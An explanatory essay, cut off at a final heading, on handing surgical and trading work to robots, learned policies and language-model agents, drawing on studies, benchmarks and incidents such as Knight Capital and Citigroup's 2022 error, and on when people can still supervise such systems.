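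Part of the explanation is that the policy's movements affect what happens next in a simulator or an animal, but not in stored recordings. A timing fault had a similar effect. In these recordings, the instruments' depth readings lagged about a third of a second behind their angle readings. A policy trained without correcting for the lag had a lower offline error than one trained with the correction (0.138 against 0.148), but it safely lifted the appendix in 19% of runs instead of 81%.

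Choosing the policy with the fewest unsafe movements would also have been a mistake, because a policy that does nothing makes none. One large model built for medical robots made unsafe movements in only 12% of runs but never completed the approach. Yee and colleagues therefore selected the design that most often completed the approach safely. A surgeon or hospital deciding whether to accept such a robot should ask how often it completes the task safely, and give little weight to a claim that it closely imitates experts.

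### Robots in the assistant's place

Other researchers automate the assistant's work rather than the surgeon's. When a surgeon closes a long wound with a continuous thread, both hands are busy with the needle and the tissue, so an assistant catches the loose thread after each stitch and holds it taut. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, trained a low-cost robot arm to do this from 160 demonstrations, which took less than an hour in total.

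The researchers first tested four kinds of policy on a thread that a person held still. The policies caught the thread in 50% to 75% of attempts, and most failures came from misjudging the thread's depth. When the researchers removed the blue surgical drape, exposing the cluttered room, the best policy's success rate fell from 75% to 50%. Another policy's rate fell from 65% to 10%, and it did nothing coherent in the other 90% of attempts.

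The best policy then assisted a surgeon sewing silicone in a live trial. The surgeon sewed five rounds of five stitches, and the policy assisted successfully with 23 of the 25 (92%). Both failures came on the fifth stitch of a round, so only three rounds were completed without a failure. Two failures are too few to tell whether their position was a coincidence.

The robot did better with the surgeon than in the stricter test, mostly because the surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as surgeons do for human assistants. The 92% success rate therefore reflects the performance of the robot and surgeon together. In the two failures, the gripper was so far off that the surgeon had to let go of an instrument to correct it. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure because it interrupts the operation, which is a sensible standard for an assistant.

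Holding the camera is another of the assistant's jobs that suits a robot. The camera robot that Zhou and colleagues tested was steadier than a junior surgeon. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports trials of automatic camera control throughout operations on living subjects. Surgeons reported a lower workload than with a human assistant, and the view was consistently better.

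In these arrangements the surgeon still frames the task, makes the cuts and places the stitches, but the relationship with the assistant changes. A human assistant can hear in the surgeon's voice that something is wrong, or ask whether to pull harder. The thread-holding robot can do neither, so the surgeon has to watch it a little and adapt to how it behaves. Wang and colleagues describe their aim as "augmentation rather than replacement". They want to spare assistants repetitive work without removing the tasks from which trainees learn.

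### The rest of the team

Robots changed the work of surgical teams before any of the robots could learn. Sergeeva, Faraj and Huysman (2020) spent 25 months following teams that used the da Vinci robot. They found that surgeons gained dexterity and a better view, but lost the sense of touch and were no longer beside the patient. Colleagues took over some of what surgeons could no longer do or sense, and over time this changed who did what, who specialised in the robot and how much standing each person had.

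A surgeon whose head is inside a console can't see a nurse's expression or notice that the assistant is struggling with an instrument, so the people at the bedside have to say aloud what the surgeon would once have seen or felt. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) finds that the console affects relationships in the team, especially when its design closes the surgeon off. It notes that scrub nurses, who hand over the instruments, learn to anticipate each surgeon's needs from unspoken cues, and it links poor communication in surgical teams to more complications and deaths.

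The same article predicts how the jobs will change next:

| Person | Work the article expects |
|---|---|
| Surgeon | Supervising, coordinating several robots and making the high-level decisions, while still operating directly at times |
| Scrub nurse | Supervising a robot that hands over and keeps track of instruments |
| Circulating nurse | Coordinating mobile robots that fetch supplies |
| Anaesthetist | Working around machines that limit access to the patient |
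| New technical staff | Calibrating robots, connecting them to hospital systems and checking what the AI models produce |

Some of these forecasts may be wrong. A hospital that is short of nurses might not want to pay for an integration engineer in every operating theatre. According to the article, AI has had limited impact in surgery so far, partly because developers have trained models on only dozens of cases. Even so, the general pattern is believable, because in nearly every row of the table, someone moves from doing a task to monitoring a machine that does it.

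The article also describes a change in authority. In open surgery, usually only the surgeon and the assistants can see the wound. Cameras gave the whole team the same view, and software could also show everyone which phase the operation has reached or which tissue looks unsafe to cut. A nurse who thinks the surgeon is making a mistake would then have evidence to point to. This could save lives, since surgeons who see themselves as the sole decision-maker sometimes ignore colleagues' concerns, with catastrophic results. But if the software's assessment conflicts with the surgeon's, the team may no longer be sure who is in charge.

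In the rabbit appendectomy, the surgeon selected the phase and could take back control. If a nurse at the bedside had noticed the jaws closing on bowel, telling the surgeon would have taken a second or two, and in two of the rabbits the policy needed only about 15 seconds for the whole procedure. A stop button within the nurse's reach would be quicker, but the team would have to agree beforehand when she may press it without asking. That decision is part of designing how the robot is used, although it is separate from the policy's parameters.

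### Enhancing the surgeon or replacing the surgeon's work

Battaglia and colleagues argue that research should make surgeons better instead of pursuing autonomy. They reason that controlling a machine requires a model of the desired behaviour, sensors that measure what is actually happening, and a way to reduce the difference between the two. For an autonomous surgical robot, the model would have to define good surgery mathematically, and they found no adequate definition. They also did not think AI could yet handle unexpected events well enough.

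Battaglia and colleagues recommend giving the robot more information about the surgeon. Sensors can track her eye movements, muscle activity and heart rate, which may indicate skill, effort or stress. A robot could use these measurements to estimate what she intends, and guide her hand when she drifts off course. They note that most surgical robots in or near clinical use either add no intelligence or leave the operator out of the task. They think engineers have neglected designs between these extremes because people are hard to model.

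SRT-H weakens part of this argument because Kim and colleagues trained the robot on examples, without defining good surgery mathematically. But the rabbit study suggests that the lack of a definition still causes problems. Engineers then rely on how closely the robot's movements resemble a surgeon's recorded ones, which proved a poor guide to safety.

The evidence for enhancement is also limited. Battaglia and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which a robot guided trainees' hands only as much as they needed. The eight novices with guidance learned faster than the eight without, but the difference was not statistically significant. There are no studies on patient outcomes for guidance or autonomy. Surgeons may also dislike having a machine monitor their stress, particularly if the hospital keeps the data.

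The main reply to Battaglia and colleagues is that many patients have no surgeon for a robot to enhance. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* cites an estimated global shortfall of 143.1 million operations a year. In UC San Diego's *The Robot Will See You Now*, the roboticist Michael Yip argues that today's surgical robots can't close such gaps because they are expensive and only highly trained doctors can operate them. One of the surgeons in the humanoid project told ABC News that he could imagine a humanoid robot on a ship or in a village.

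In their 2026 article on autonomous and microrobotic surgery, Yang and colleagues give a more specific example. More than 690,000 people in the US have an ischaemic stroke each year, in which a clot blocks blood flow to the brain. Doctors can remove some clots by steering a thin tube through the blood vessels, but rural patients often lose valuable time travelling to a large hospital for this. Yang and colleagues propose putting a robot in the local hospital. Local staff, with modest training, would insert the tube into a vessel. After a clinician had approved the plan, the robot would steer the tube to the brain, which is the hardest part, and a specialist could supervise from a distance.

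This proposal is closer to Battaglia and colleagues' view than one would expect from the labels. Yang and colleagues see little need to automate a whole procedure and want the robot to improve the abilities of existing staff. They make a similar case for repairing the heart's mitral valve through a catheter, where success improves markedly after about 50 cases and is still improving at 200. A robot that helped a less experienced doctor perform like one who has done 200 cases would be an enhancement, even if it did part of the steering itself.

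The argument from access depends on what is scarce. If the surgeon is too far away, teleoperation may be enough, and doctors have already treated coronary arteries from about 20 miles away, although Yang and colleagues doubt that teleoperation alone can justify the cost of a robot for work inside blood vessels. If surgeons' hours are scarce, a robot that needs constant supervision doesn't help much. A surgeon with 1,000 operating hours a year can do 500 two-hour operations, whether she sews or watches a robot sew at the same speed. She could do 2,000 only if each took half an hour of her time and the robot worked without her for the rest.

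Besides a surgeon, an operation needs an anaesthetist, nurses, blood, clean instruments and somewhere for the patient to recover. Some places are short of several of these at once, and a surgical robot supplies none of them. The robot would also need someone to maintain it.

A hospital with no surgeon is the hardest case for supporters of autonomy. A robot could do the most good there, since the alternative may be no operation. But Krieger's reassurance about SRT-H was that a surgeon could always take over, and when the robot stopped in the fourth rabbit, a person finished the operation by hand. A remote specialist could replace that person only if the connection held and the robot's arms still worked. Until local staff can correct a robot's failures, it would be most dangerous for the patients with the least access to a surgeon.

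## How the trader's role changes

A sales trader buys and sells for clients, without owning the shares herself, and tries to get a better price than the client's limit. This work is the trading equivalent of a surgeon's cutting and sewing. By 2018, according to le Calvez and Cliff, machines had replaced almost all the human sales traders in markets where trades take effect immediately. Most of the people still involved decide what the programs should aim for, which program handles an order, how much it may risk and when to stop it.

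Programs and people both work from the order book, the exchange's running list of offers to buy or sell that nobody has accepted yet. In an example from le Calvez and Cliff, buyers are bidding for 10 shares at $1.52 and 60 at $1.50, while sellers are offering 20 at $1.55 and 50 at $1.62. These are limit orders, which wait until someone accepts their price. The 3-cent gap between the best bid and the best offer is the spread. To sell 50 shares immediately, a trader sends a market order, which takes the best bids in turn. She sells 10 shares at $1.52 and 40 at $1.50, an average of $1.504, and the best remaining bid is now $1.50. She could instead offer the shares at $1.54 and wait, but other traders would see that someone wants to sell, and the price might fall before anyone bought.

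### One order in four arrangements

The pension fund that wants to sell two million shares by Friday has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose it is Monday and the shares trade at about $40.

If the fund uses a human broker, she decides when to sell each piece. When bids become scarce, she can wait an hour or call a client who might take 300,000 shares at once. She can also question the order. If she knows the fund owns only 200,000 shares, she will probably call the fund before selling two million. Her own trading speed limits how fast the sale can go.

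With a fixed execution algorithm, the fund's trader picks a program from a menu and fills in its settings. A common choice aims for the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP:

VWAP = Σ(price × shares) ÷ Σ shares

The volume-weighted average price (VWAP) covers every trade in the market over the period. If 300 shares trade at $40 and 100 at $39, the VWAP is $39.75. To get close to the VWAP, the algorithm sells in step with the market's usual volume. The trader might allow it to sell 400,000 shares a day, at no less than $38. If 15% of a day's trading usually happens in the first half-hour, the algorithm sells 60,000 shares then. Anyone can print this schedule in advance, so a colleague who sees that 150,000 shares have sold in the first half-hour knows something is wrong.

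A learned execution policy has no schedule to print. Researchers might train it with a reward based on the average sale price, minus a penalty for any shares left at the deadline. The trader still sets the number of shares, the deadline and the lowest price, but the policy uses the order book to determine the size and time of each order. It might sell 150,000 shares in the first half-hour because there are many bids, which could be what the researchers wanted. The trader can cancel the order as easily as before, but she can no longer tell from the figure of 150,000 whether she should.

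Le Calvez and Cliff describe how a firm could get such a policy from a skilled sales trader. The firm would record every client order she receives, every quote she issues and every change in the order book, with accurate times, and use speech recognition if she trades by telephone. A network trained on these records might eventually replace her. However, their experiment copied a program, and a human trader may act on information that isn't in the records, such as a remark she heard at lunch.

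In the last arrangement, a machine creates the order to sell. A language model is a neural network trained on text to produce more text. It becomes an agent when engineers connect it to tools, such as a news search and a trading account. A person at the fund gives the agent a broad aim, perhaps to beat the market without ever losing more than 10%. The agent reads the news, concludes that the company is in trouble and decides to sell all two million shares by Friday. It has then done much of the framing that the portfolio manager used to do. It might carry out the sale with the same VWAP algorithm as the human trader.

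| Arrangement | Who frames the sale | Who chooses each order's size and time | Who carries it out | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human broker | Portfolio manager | Broker | Broker | Fund's trader or broker |
| Fixed execution algorithm | Portfolio manager, with a benchmark the trader picks | A schedule that people wrote | The algorithm | Trader or monitoring desk |
| Learned execution policy | Portfolio manager, and researchers through the reward and data | The policy | The policy | Trader or monitoring desk |
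| Language-model agent | The agent, within a broad aim that a person sets | The agent, or an algorithm it selects | Usually an execution algorithm | Whoever approves its orders or controls its account |

Human approval is more practical for the agent than for the execution policy, even though the agent has taken over more of the decision. A five-day sale can wait ten minutes while the portfolio manager reads the agent's reasons. But an execution policy may send several orders a second, too many for anyone to approve each one, so people have to set its limits in advance.

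### Who does the trader's work now

Between late 2017 and late 2020, researchers interviewed people across the trading industry about their work with algorithms. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) uses 182 of these interviews, including 45 with people who applied machine learning to trading, investment or risk. The interviewees' accounts may differ from what they actually did, and attitudes may have changed since 2020. But trading firms guard their methods closely, and few outsiders have had this much access.

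#### The researcher

Researchers, known as quants, choose the data and set the objective. They then have to judge whether the trading rules the system develops are any good.

This is difficult because of overfitting, in which a model treats accidents in its training data as patterns that will recur. If a researcher tries 1,000 worthless strategies on past prices, and each has a 1% chance of looking profitable by luck, about ten will look profitable. Researchers therefore test a model on data kept out of its training, but even this check becomes less reliable if they keep trying new models until one passes. Twelve of the 45 machine-learning users brought up overfitting. Some of them kept their models simple because coincidences are harder to spot in a model that nobody can follow.

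#### The trader and the managers

The trader or portfolio manager decides whether to put money behind a model, which algorithm to use for an order, and what limits to set. One quant at a US hedge fund told Hansen and Borch that traders "would never put money on something they do not understand". The quant added that many traders have degrees in mathematics or physics but forget the material after a few years without practice. The quant expected linear regression, which adds up a few weighted inputs, to survive because people find it intuitive, whereas in a network with ten or more layers "you cannot keep track".

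A quant at a large UK hedge fund helped build a model that did well on ten years of past data and was the best the team had ever produced. Senior managers refused to trade on it because nobody could explain where its predictions came from. Hansen and Borch also cite reports that the asset managers Man Group and BlackRock shelved models they found too opaque.

The managers had reason to refuse, since an overfitted model would also produce ten good years in a test. An explanation would have helped them tell skill from coincidence. They had also kept an important decision role, because they could reject a whole method of choosing trades without judging any single trade. But their caution may not protect the market much. Hansen and Borch found a smaller number of firms that were entirely committed to complex models, so a model that one firm rejects as too opaque may be acceptable to another.

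In *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading*, Borch (2022) drew on 213 interviews to study delegation in such firms. Anyone who delegates a decision risks that the other party has different goals or knows more. A manager who suspects this of a human trader can ask why she sold. With some machine-learning systems, even the researcher who built the system lacks insight into how and why it produced a trading rule. Borch argues that this worsens the delegation problem and changes its form. The manager now depends on the researcher's judgement of a system that neither of them fully understands. Some firms try to reduce this dependence. In *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, Borch and Min followed one firm's efforts to explain the predictions of its deep neural network.

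#### The risk manager

A risk manager estimates how much a firm could lose and can demand that it reduce its positions. Hansen and Borch describe a team at a European bank that lends money to trading firms and settles their trades. Each day the team calculates how much collateral each client must keep at the bank, based on the most its portfolio might plausibly lose by the next day. The usual statistical models assume fairly normal markets and would miss a client whose trading program had gone wrong.

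The team therefore trained a neural network to look for unusual patterns among the eight to ten million transactions the bank processes worldwide each day. The head of the team gave the example of a client that usually makes one trade a second and suddenly makes 10,000. He would call the client to ask whether it had changed its strategy or had a fault. The network flags the unusual trading, and a person finds out the cause. This arrangement seems sensible because the call is useful even if the network doesn't explain why it flagged the pattern. However, the example was hypothetical, and it doesn't show how often the network finds a real fault or raises a false alarm.

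#### The desk that watches and halts

Large firms also have people who monitor orders while the programs carry them out. They may have the authority to halt an order, or to release one that the software has suspended. To do this well, they need to know what the trader was trying to achieve.

An incident at Citigroup's London trading firm in May 2018 shows what can happen when the people monitoring orders miss part of a trade. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks and large investment firms, describes an order to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The two halves were supposed to cancel out, so that the trade would only move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both halves because they were too large. The monitoring desk noticed only the rejected purchase, split it up and sent an order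 for two million shares before the closing auction ended. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

The people on the monitoring desk did their job, but nobody had told them that the two halves of the trade belonged together, and their software didn't link the two. They had taken over choosing and carrying out part of the trade without knowing how the trader had framed it.

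### How far AI trades without approval

No central bank or market regulator seems to have published a figure for 2025 or 2026 on how much trading is done by AI without human approval. The nearest official numbers are from the UK and cover all of financial services, including insurance claims and fraud checks. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75% of firms already used AI. Finextra reports that the survey covered 118 firms and that nearly half of those using AI only partly understood it.

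The Stack reports that 55% of the AI uses in the survey involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% (about 13% of all uses) were semi-autonomous, with a person handling critical or ambiguous decisions. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous, and most uses were of low importance to the firm.

These figures are about two years old, and agents have spread since then. According to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026), the same two institutions opened a new survey in 2026 that covers agents, with results due by the end of the year. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still relied on the 2024 figures. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) by CCAF, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes an industry moving quickly towards increasingly autonomous agents.

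The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That would be about 58% of all the firms, which is much higher than the UK's one in 50. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the UK figure is a share of uses, not firms. A firm with a single agent that answers routine emails without approval might well be part of the 58%.

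Surveys of AI also leave out many trades that no person approves individually. A trader who starts a VWAP algorithm doesn't approve each order it sends, and a firm may not count a program with a fixed schedule as AI. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, found that most algorithms at brokers and trading firms still followed instructions that people had defined. Machines acting alone therefore became normal in trading well before machine learning did.

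### Tests of language-model traders

Researchers have begun to test whether language-model agents can choose trades. *StockBench* (2025) ran agents for four months on share prices from after the models' training, so the models couldn't have memorised them. Buying the shares and holding them returned 0.4%. Most of the agents did better, and several returned more than 2%. The best agents also had a smaller largest fall from a peak, at around 11% to 14% compared with 15.2% for holding. Models trained to reason at length didn't consistently beat other models.

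*StockBench* concludes that the agents can trade profitably, but four months is too short to establish this. Suppose an agent returns 2%, which is 1.6 percentage points more than holding the shares, and the daily gap between the two returns typically varies by 0.5 points. Over about 80 trading days, luck alone would typically produce a gap of 0.5 × √80, or about 4.5 points, which is more than the agent's lead. If the agent kept gaining 0.02 points a day, its lead would take about 2,500 trading days, or ten years, to reach twice the typical effect of luck, and nobody will run the same model for that long.

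*When Agents Trade* (2025) tested agents with live prices for shares and cryptocurrencies, and also found that they could make a profit. But one agent's return on Tesla shares ranged from a loss of 38.72% to a gain of 21.91%, depending on which language model it used. Much of that range may be luck, but whoever selects the model is still making a large decision about the fund's money, possibly without thinking of it as a trading decision. A model's general reputation is little help in making that choice. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested models with live data from US shares and a prediction market, and found that a high score on a popular ranking of chatbots didn't mean better trading.

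*PredictionMarketBench* (2026) replayed four markets in which people bet on events such as football results and the price of bitcoin. It compared a small language model with an agent that traded at random and a simple rule, based on Bollinger bands, that bet an unusual price would return to its recent average.

| Trader | Total return | Contracts traded | Profit or loss per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
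| Written rule | +1.67% | 714 | +9.3 cents |
| Random agent | −0.13% | 83 | −6.2 cents |
| Language-model agent | −2.77% | 2,077 | −5.3 cents |

The language model lost over 20 times as much as the random agent, but slightly less per contract. Its main fault was apparently trading too much, which a person could limit by capping its trades. The written rule's success is less impressive than it looks, because 96% of its profit came from the bitcoin market. The test covered only four markets, so it can't show which approach is better in general.

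All four tests predate the models released since February 2026, so they may understate what current agents can do. Before letting an agent trade without approval, a fund would also need to know more than the agent's returns, including how it handles a badly specified order or a loss of price data. Both problems occurred together at Citigroup in 2022.

### Three incidents without learned systems

#### The flash crash of May 2010

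On 6 May 2010, an algorithm began selling 75,000 futures contracts for a mutual fund company based in Kansas City. The contracts tracked the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and were worth $4.1 billion. Min and Borch, drawing on the official investigation, describe what followed:

1. High-speed programs detected the pressure to sell in the order book. Because this often comes before a fall in price, they sold too.
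2. Their sales pushed the price down further, which led other programs to sell, and the fall spread from futures to shares.
3. The New York Stock Exchange's public data for several shares fell more than 20 seconds behind, while the direct data that fast trading firms buy were delayed by only about 0.008 seconds.
4. Firms compare the two sources to catch errors. When they didn't match, many programs stopped trading automatically, leaving fewer buyers.
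5. Some shares traded at one cent. The market lost about $1 trillion in value in under half an hour, mostly within five minutes.
6. The futures exchange halted trading for five seconds, and both markets then recovered.

The weak part of the mutual fund company's decision seems to have been its framing. The algorithm kept selling until all 75,000 contracts were gone, so either it had no instruction to stop if the price collapsed, or the price never fell far enough to trigger one. A human broker would probably have called the client when the price collapsed.

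The firms that stopped trading each had a good reason to distrust their data. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whom Min and Borch quote, calls this "individually prudent, rule-bound behavior" that can produce collective turmoil. The regulators didn't think these data checks played a dominant part in the crash, but later researchers challenged that view. Stop-loss orders can cause a similar spiral. They sell automatically when a price falls to a set level, and each sale may push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

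Each firm had framed its own problem, and for most of the crash nobody was making decisions for the market as a whole, except the exchange that imposed the five-second halt. According to MacKenzie's research, some human specialists on the New York trading floor also reduced the turmoil a little.

#### Knight Capital in August 2012

On 1 August 2012, old, unused code at Knight Capital, a major US trading firm, unexpectedly became active and sent millions of unintended orders. Min and Borch report that Knight lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Other traders received better or worse prices than they would otherwise have had. A competitor soon bought the firm.

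Nobody had framed, proposed or chosen these trades. The failure began when the system carried out trades using code that had no current purpose. It became a disaster because monitoring was too slow, and the orders continued for 45 minutes. According to Min and Borch, the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event.

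#### Citigroup in May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's order. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what went wrong almost minute by minute.

At 8:48, the desk that monitored orders from the firm's own traders handed its duties to another desk because of staff leave. At 8:54, the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit of the index was worth over $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

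The trader then checked a field that should have shown the basket's value, calculated as the number of units times the index price. The price data were unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

At 8:56, a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the rest were hard blocks. The warning about the basket's total size didn't show the size, again because of the missing data. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without reading the whole list. A final box showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

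| Stage | Number of share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to a VWAP algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls during the sale | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

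Within seconds, the monitoring software produced 284 alerts, one for each order. The desk covering for the absent staff normally handled clients' orders, and it escalated none of the alerts. As European shares fell, people on the desk called colleagues and checked news services to find out why. A separate team was watching for signs of a disorderly market, but the PRA found that its software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the sale had ended, and waited four hours before following up.

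The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07 by looking at a different system, which measured the desk's overall risk. It should have shown that the desk would gain if about $1.1 billion of shares rose. Instead, it showed that the desk was betting on a fall in $800 million of shares, and that figure was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10. An index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the firm lost $48 million.

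People in several decision roles made mistakes. The trader made an error executing the order, then approved it without taking in the warnings. The people responsible for monitoring missed what was happening. Managers had already set poor limits. Since 2013, Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total value of a basket, which would have stopped the whole order, but the London desk had none. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, the firm loosened this limit from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it again until after the incident.

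The trader ignored 711 warnings, but reading them all would have meant scrolling through nearly 40 screens. A person who has to approve that many messages will probably learn to click past them. Ignoring the last box is harder to excuse, because it showed a single figure, $196 billion.

### Speed, delegation and learning

Speed matters in these incidents mainly relative to how long people take to understand what is happening. At Knight Capital, the orders went out so fast that a delay of minutes cost tens of millions of dollars. At Citigroup, the VWAP algorithm spread the mistaken sale over the day, which gave the trader time to stop most of it. In the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled, the algorithm sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. A human broker would have been slower still, and would almost certainly have asked whether the client had $444 billion of shares to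 sell.

Delegating work to machines made the original mistakes more dangerous because the machines carried out instructions exactly as entered. It also split the remaining work among people who each had only part of the information. The trader at Citigroup knew the intended size of the sale but wasn't watching the alerts, and the desk that received the alerts didn't know the intended size.

None of these incidents required a learning system, so we can't tell from them whether learned policies are more or less dangerous. If Citigroup had used a learned policy instead of its VWAP algorithm, the policy would have received an order thousands of times larger than intended, and perhaps far larger than any in its training. It might have sold slowly or done something nobody had seen before. Replacing the fixed algorithm with a learned one would not have fixed the missing basket limit or the filtered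 alerts.

The incidents suggest that learning could make an investigation harder. Regulators could trace Citigroup's loss to a number in the wrong box, a default price of −1 and a limit set at 15%, and could say which of these would have prevented the sale if set differently. If a learned policy had chosen the harmful orders, there might have been no single setting that caused the loss.

No well-documented market accident appears to have begun with something a trading system had learned. The closest case in the field studies is an outage in February 2017 at Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff. Since 2014, the firm had traded only with strategies that its machine-learning system produced. The system ran on a server beside the futures exchange near Chicago, and staff in London monitored it through two undersea cables until a ship's anchor cut both.

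The system kept trading normally, but the staff could no longer monitor it closely. The head of trading, rather than the machine-learning experts, led the response. He switched to a slower monitoring tool from the exchange, decided it wasn't good enough, and shut the system down. Min and Borch, who interviewed 18 people at the firm and read its incident reports, point out that trading firms routinely shut systems down when they are losing too much money. Tyler Capital did so only because its staff couldn't monitor the system well enough.

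The shutdown took almost 30 minutes. A firm losing money at Knight Capital's average rate would have lost over $300 million in that time. The comparison is a little unfair, since Tyler Capital's system was working properly, and Min and Borch expect that most firms would react much faster to a critical fault. In 2018, Tyler Capital hired a US law firm to help simulate a catastrophe in which its strategies interacted badly while monitoring was defective. Engineers had to loosen some of the system's controls to make this possible. The lawyers judged the normal protections "extremely strong", but Tyler Capital was paying them and had an interest in presenting itself as a model for the industry.

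The lack of a documented accident is only weak evidence that learned trading systems are safe. Most of the algorithms Min and Borch encountered still followed rules written by people, so there were fewer learned systems to fail. Firms also have little reason to publicise their losses. A learned policy that sold a pension fund's shares slightly too cheaply every day could cost the fund a great deal over years without causing an incident for a regulator to investigate.

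## Whether a person can supervise such a system

A policy that sells slightly too cheaply every day may have someone watching it the whole time. She sees every order and could cancel any of them, but nothing on her screen looks wrong. Supervision means watching a system act, with the authority and the means to correct or stop it. It works only if four conditions hold at the same time:

1. The person can see what matters.
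2. She understands it well enough to judge whether the system is doing the right thing.
3. She can act before the harm is done.
4. She has the authority to take over, and enough skill to finish the task or bring it to a safe stop.

During the cheap sales, the staff at Tyler Capital did not meet the condition about understanding, because they could no longer see enough after the anchor cut the cables. They still had the authority to shut the system down. In a hospital without a surgeon, nobody would have the skill to take over, even if the local staff saw the problem at once.

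How demanding these conditions are depends on when the person gets involved. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, Dowding and Taylor (2024) follow common usage in calling a person "in the loop" if the system recommends and she decides, "on the loop" if the system decides and she can override it, and "out of the loop" if nobody can override individual decisions. In an operating room or on a trading desk, these roles amount to approving each step, watching with a stop button, and reviewing the results afterwards. A reviewer can't undo a cut or a sale, but she can change what the system is allowed to do next time.

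### What happens in two seconds

Suppose a person needs two seconds to notice a problem and react. What the system does in the meantime is simply

speed × reaction time

In two seconds, a surgical instrument moving at 50 mm per second travels 100 mm, about the width of a hand, and a trading program that sends 1,000 orders a second sends 2,000.

Choosing people with faster reactions wouldn't help much, because Cummings puts the neuromuscular lag alone at about half a second in every human. In that time, the blade can still travel 25 mm, or the trading system can place 500 orders. The same formula gives the highest speed at which a stop button is useful. A surgeon with a two-second reaction time can protect a bile duct 2 mm from the blade only if the blade moves at 1 mm per second or less. At 50 mm per second, she would have 0.04 seconds to react.

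Approving orders takes a person longer than stopping the program. A person who needs ten seconds to consider each order can approve 360 an hour if she does nothing else, so she would need nearly three hours to get through one second of the fast program's output.

| System | What it does in two seconds | Approving each step | Watching with a stop button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that proposes one stitch a minute and waits | Nothing | Possible | Possible |
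| Instrument moving at 1 mm per second | Moves 2 mm | Possible for the plan, but not for each small movement | Possible if the nearest danger is more than 2 mm away |
| Instrument moving at 50 mm per second | Moves 100 mm | Possible for the plan only | Too late near delicate tissue |
| Algorithm sending an order every ten seconds | Sends one order at most | Barely possible | Possible |
| Program sending 1,000 orders a second | Sends 2,000 orders | Impossible | Can only shorten a fault |

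People can review the results afterwards at any of these speeds, as long as the system keeps good records.

A stop button is worth having even with the fastest program. At Knight Capital's average rate of loss, stopping the program after two seconds would have limited losses to about $340,000, instead of more than $460 million. A stop button can limit harm that builds up, but it can't prevent harm done in a single movement, such as cutting the wrong duct. A person can also react within two seconds only if she is paying attention and knows what she is looking at.

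### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave reasons to doubt that assumption. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which is mostly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.
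2. Taking over requires manual skill, but physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine control of timing and strength. An expert who has spent years watching may have become a beginner again.
3. It also requires knowledge of how the process behaves. People acquire this by using it, and they have trouble recalling what they rarely need.
4. The operator needs an up-to-date picture of what is going on as well. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one.
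5. Monitoring is unreliable, because even a highly motivated person can't watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour and stay effective.
6. The owners installed the computer because it decides better than the operator. She therefore can't check its decisions properly as it makes them, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.
7. A takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, so the operator then needs more skill than usual.

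Bainbridge concluded that automation gives the operator a task that only someone still controlling the process can do. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore require the most investment in operator training.

Some of these premises fit surgery and trading better than others. The half-hour limit applies to quiet displays, and SRT-H's frequent corrections and the short runs in the rabbits gave the supervisor little time to get bored. A trader who watches an execution algorithm all day is closer to Bainbridge's plant operator. A surgeon at the table has seen what led up to a fault, whereas the Citigroup desk covering for absent colleagues had taken over only minutes before the mistake.

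The premise about checking decisions is probably stronger now than in 1983. Bainbridge had in mind computers whose decisions people could fully specify, but a learned policy has no such rule for a person to check its decisions against.

Bainbridge also warned that a good controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a suturing robot's grip on the thread is slipping and it pulls harder to compensate. The stitches look normal until the robot can no longer do this, and the surgeon takes over at the worst moment. Bainbridge advised building automatic systems that fail obviously.

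### Trusting too much and looking too little

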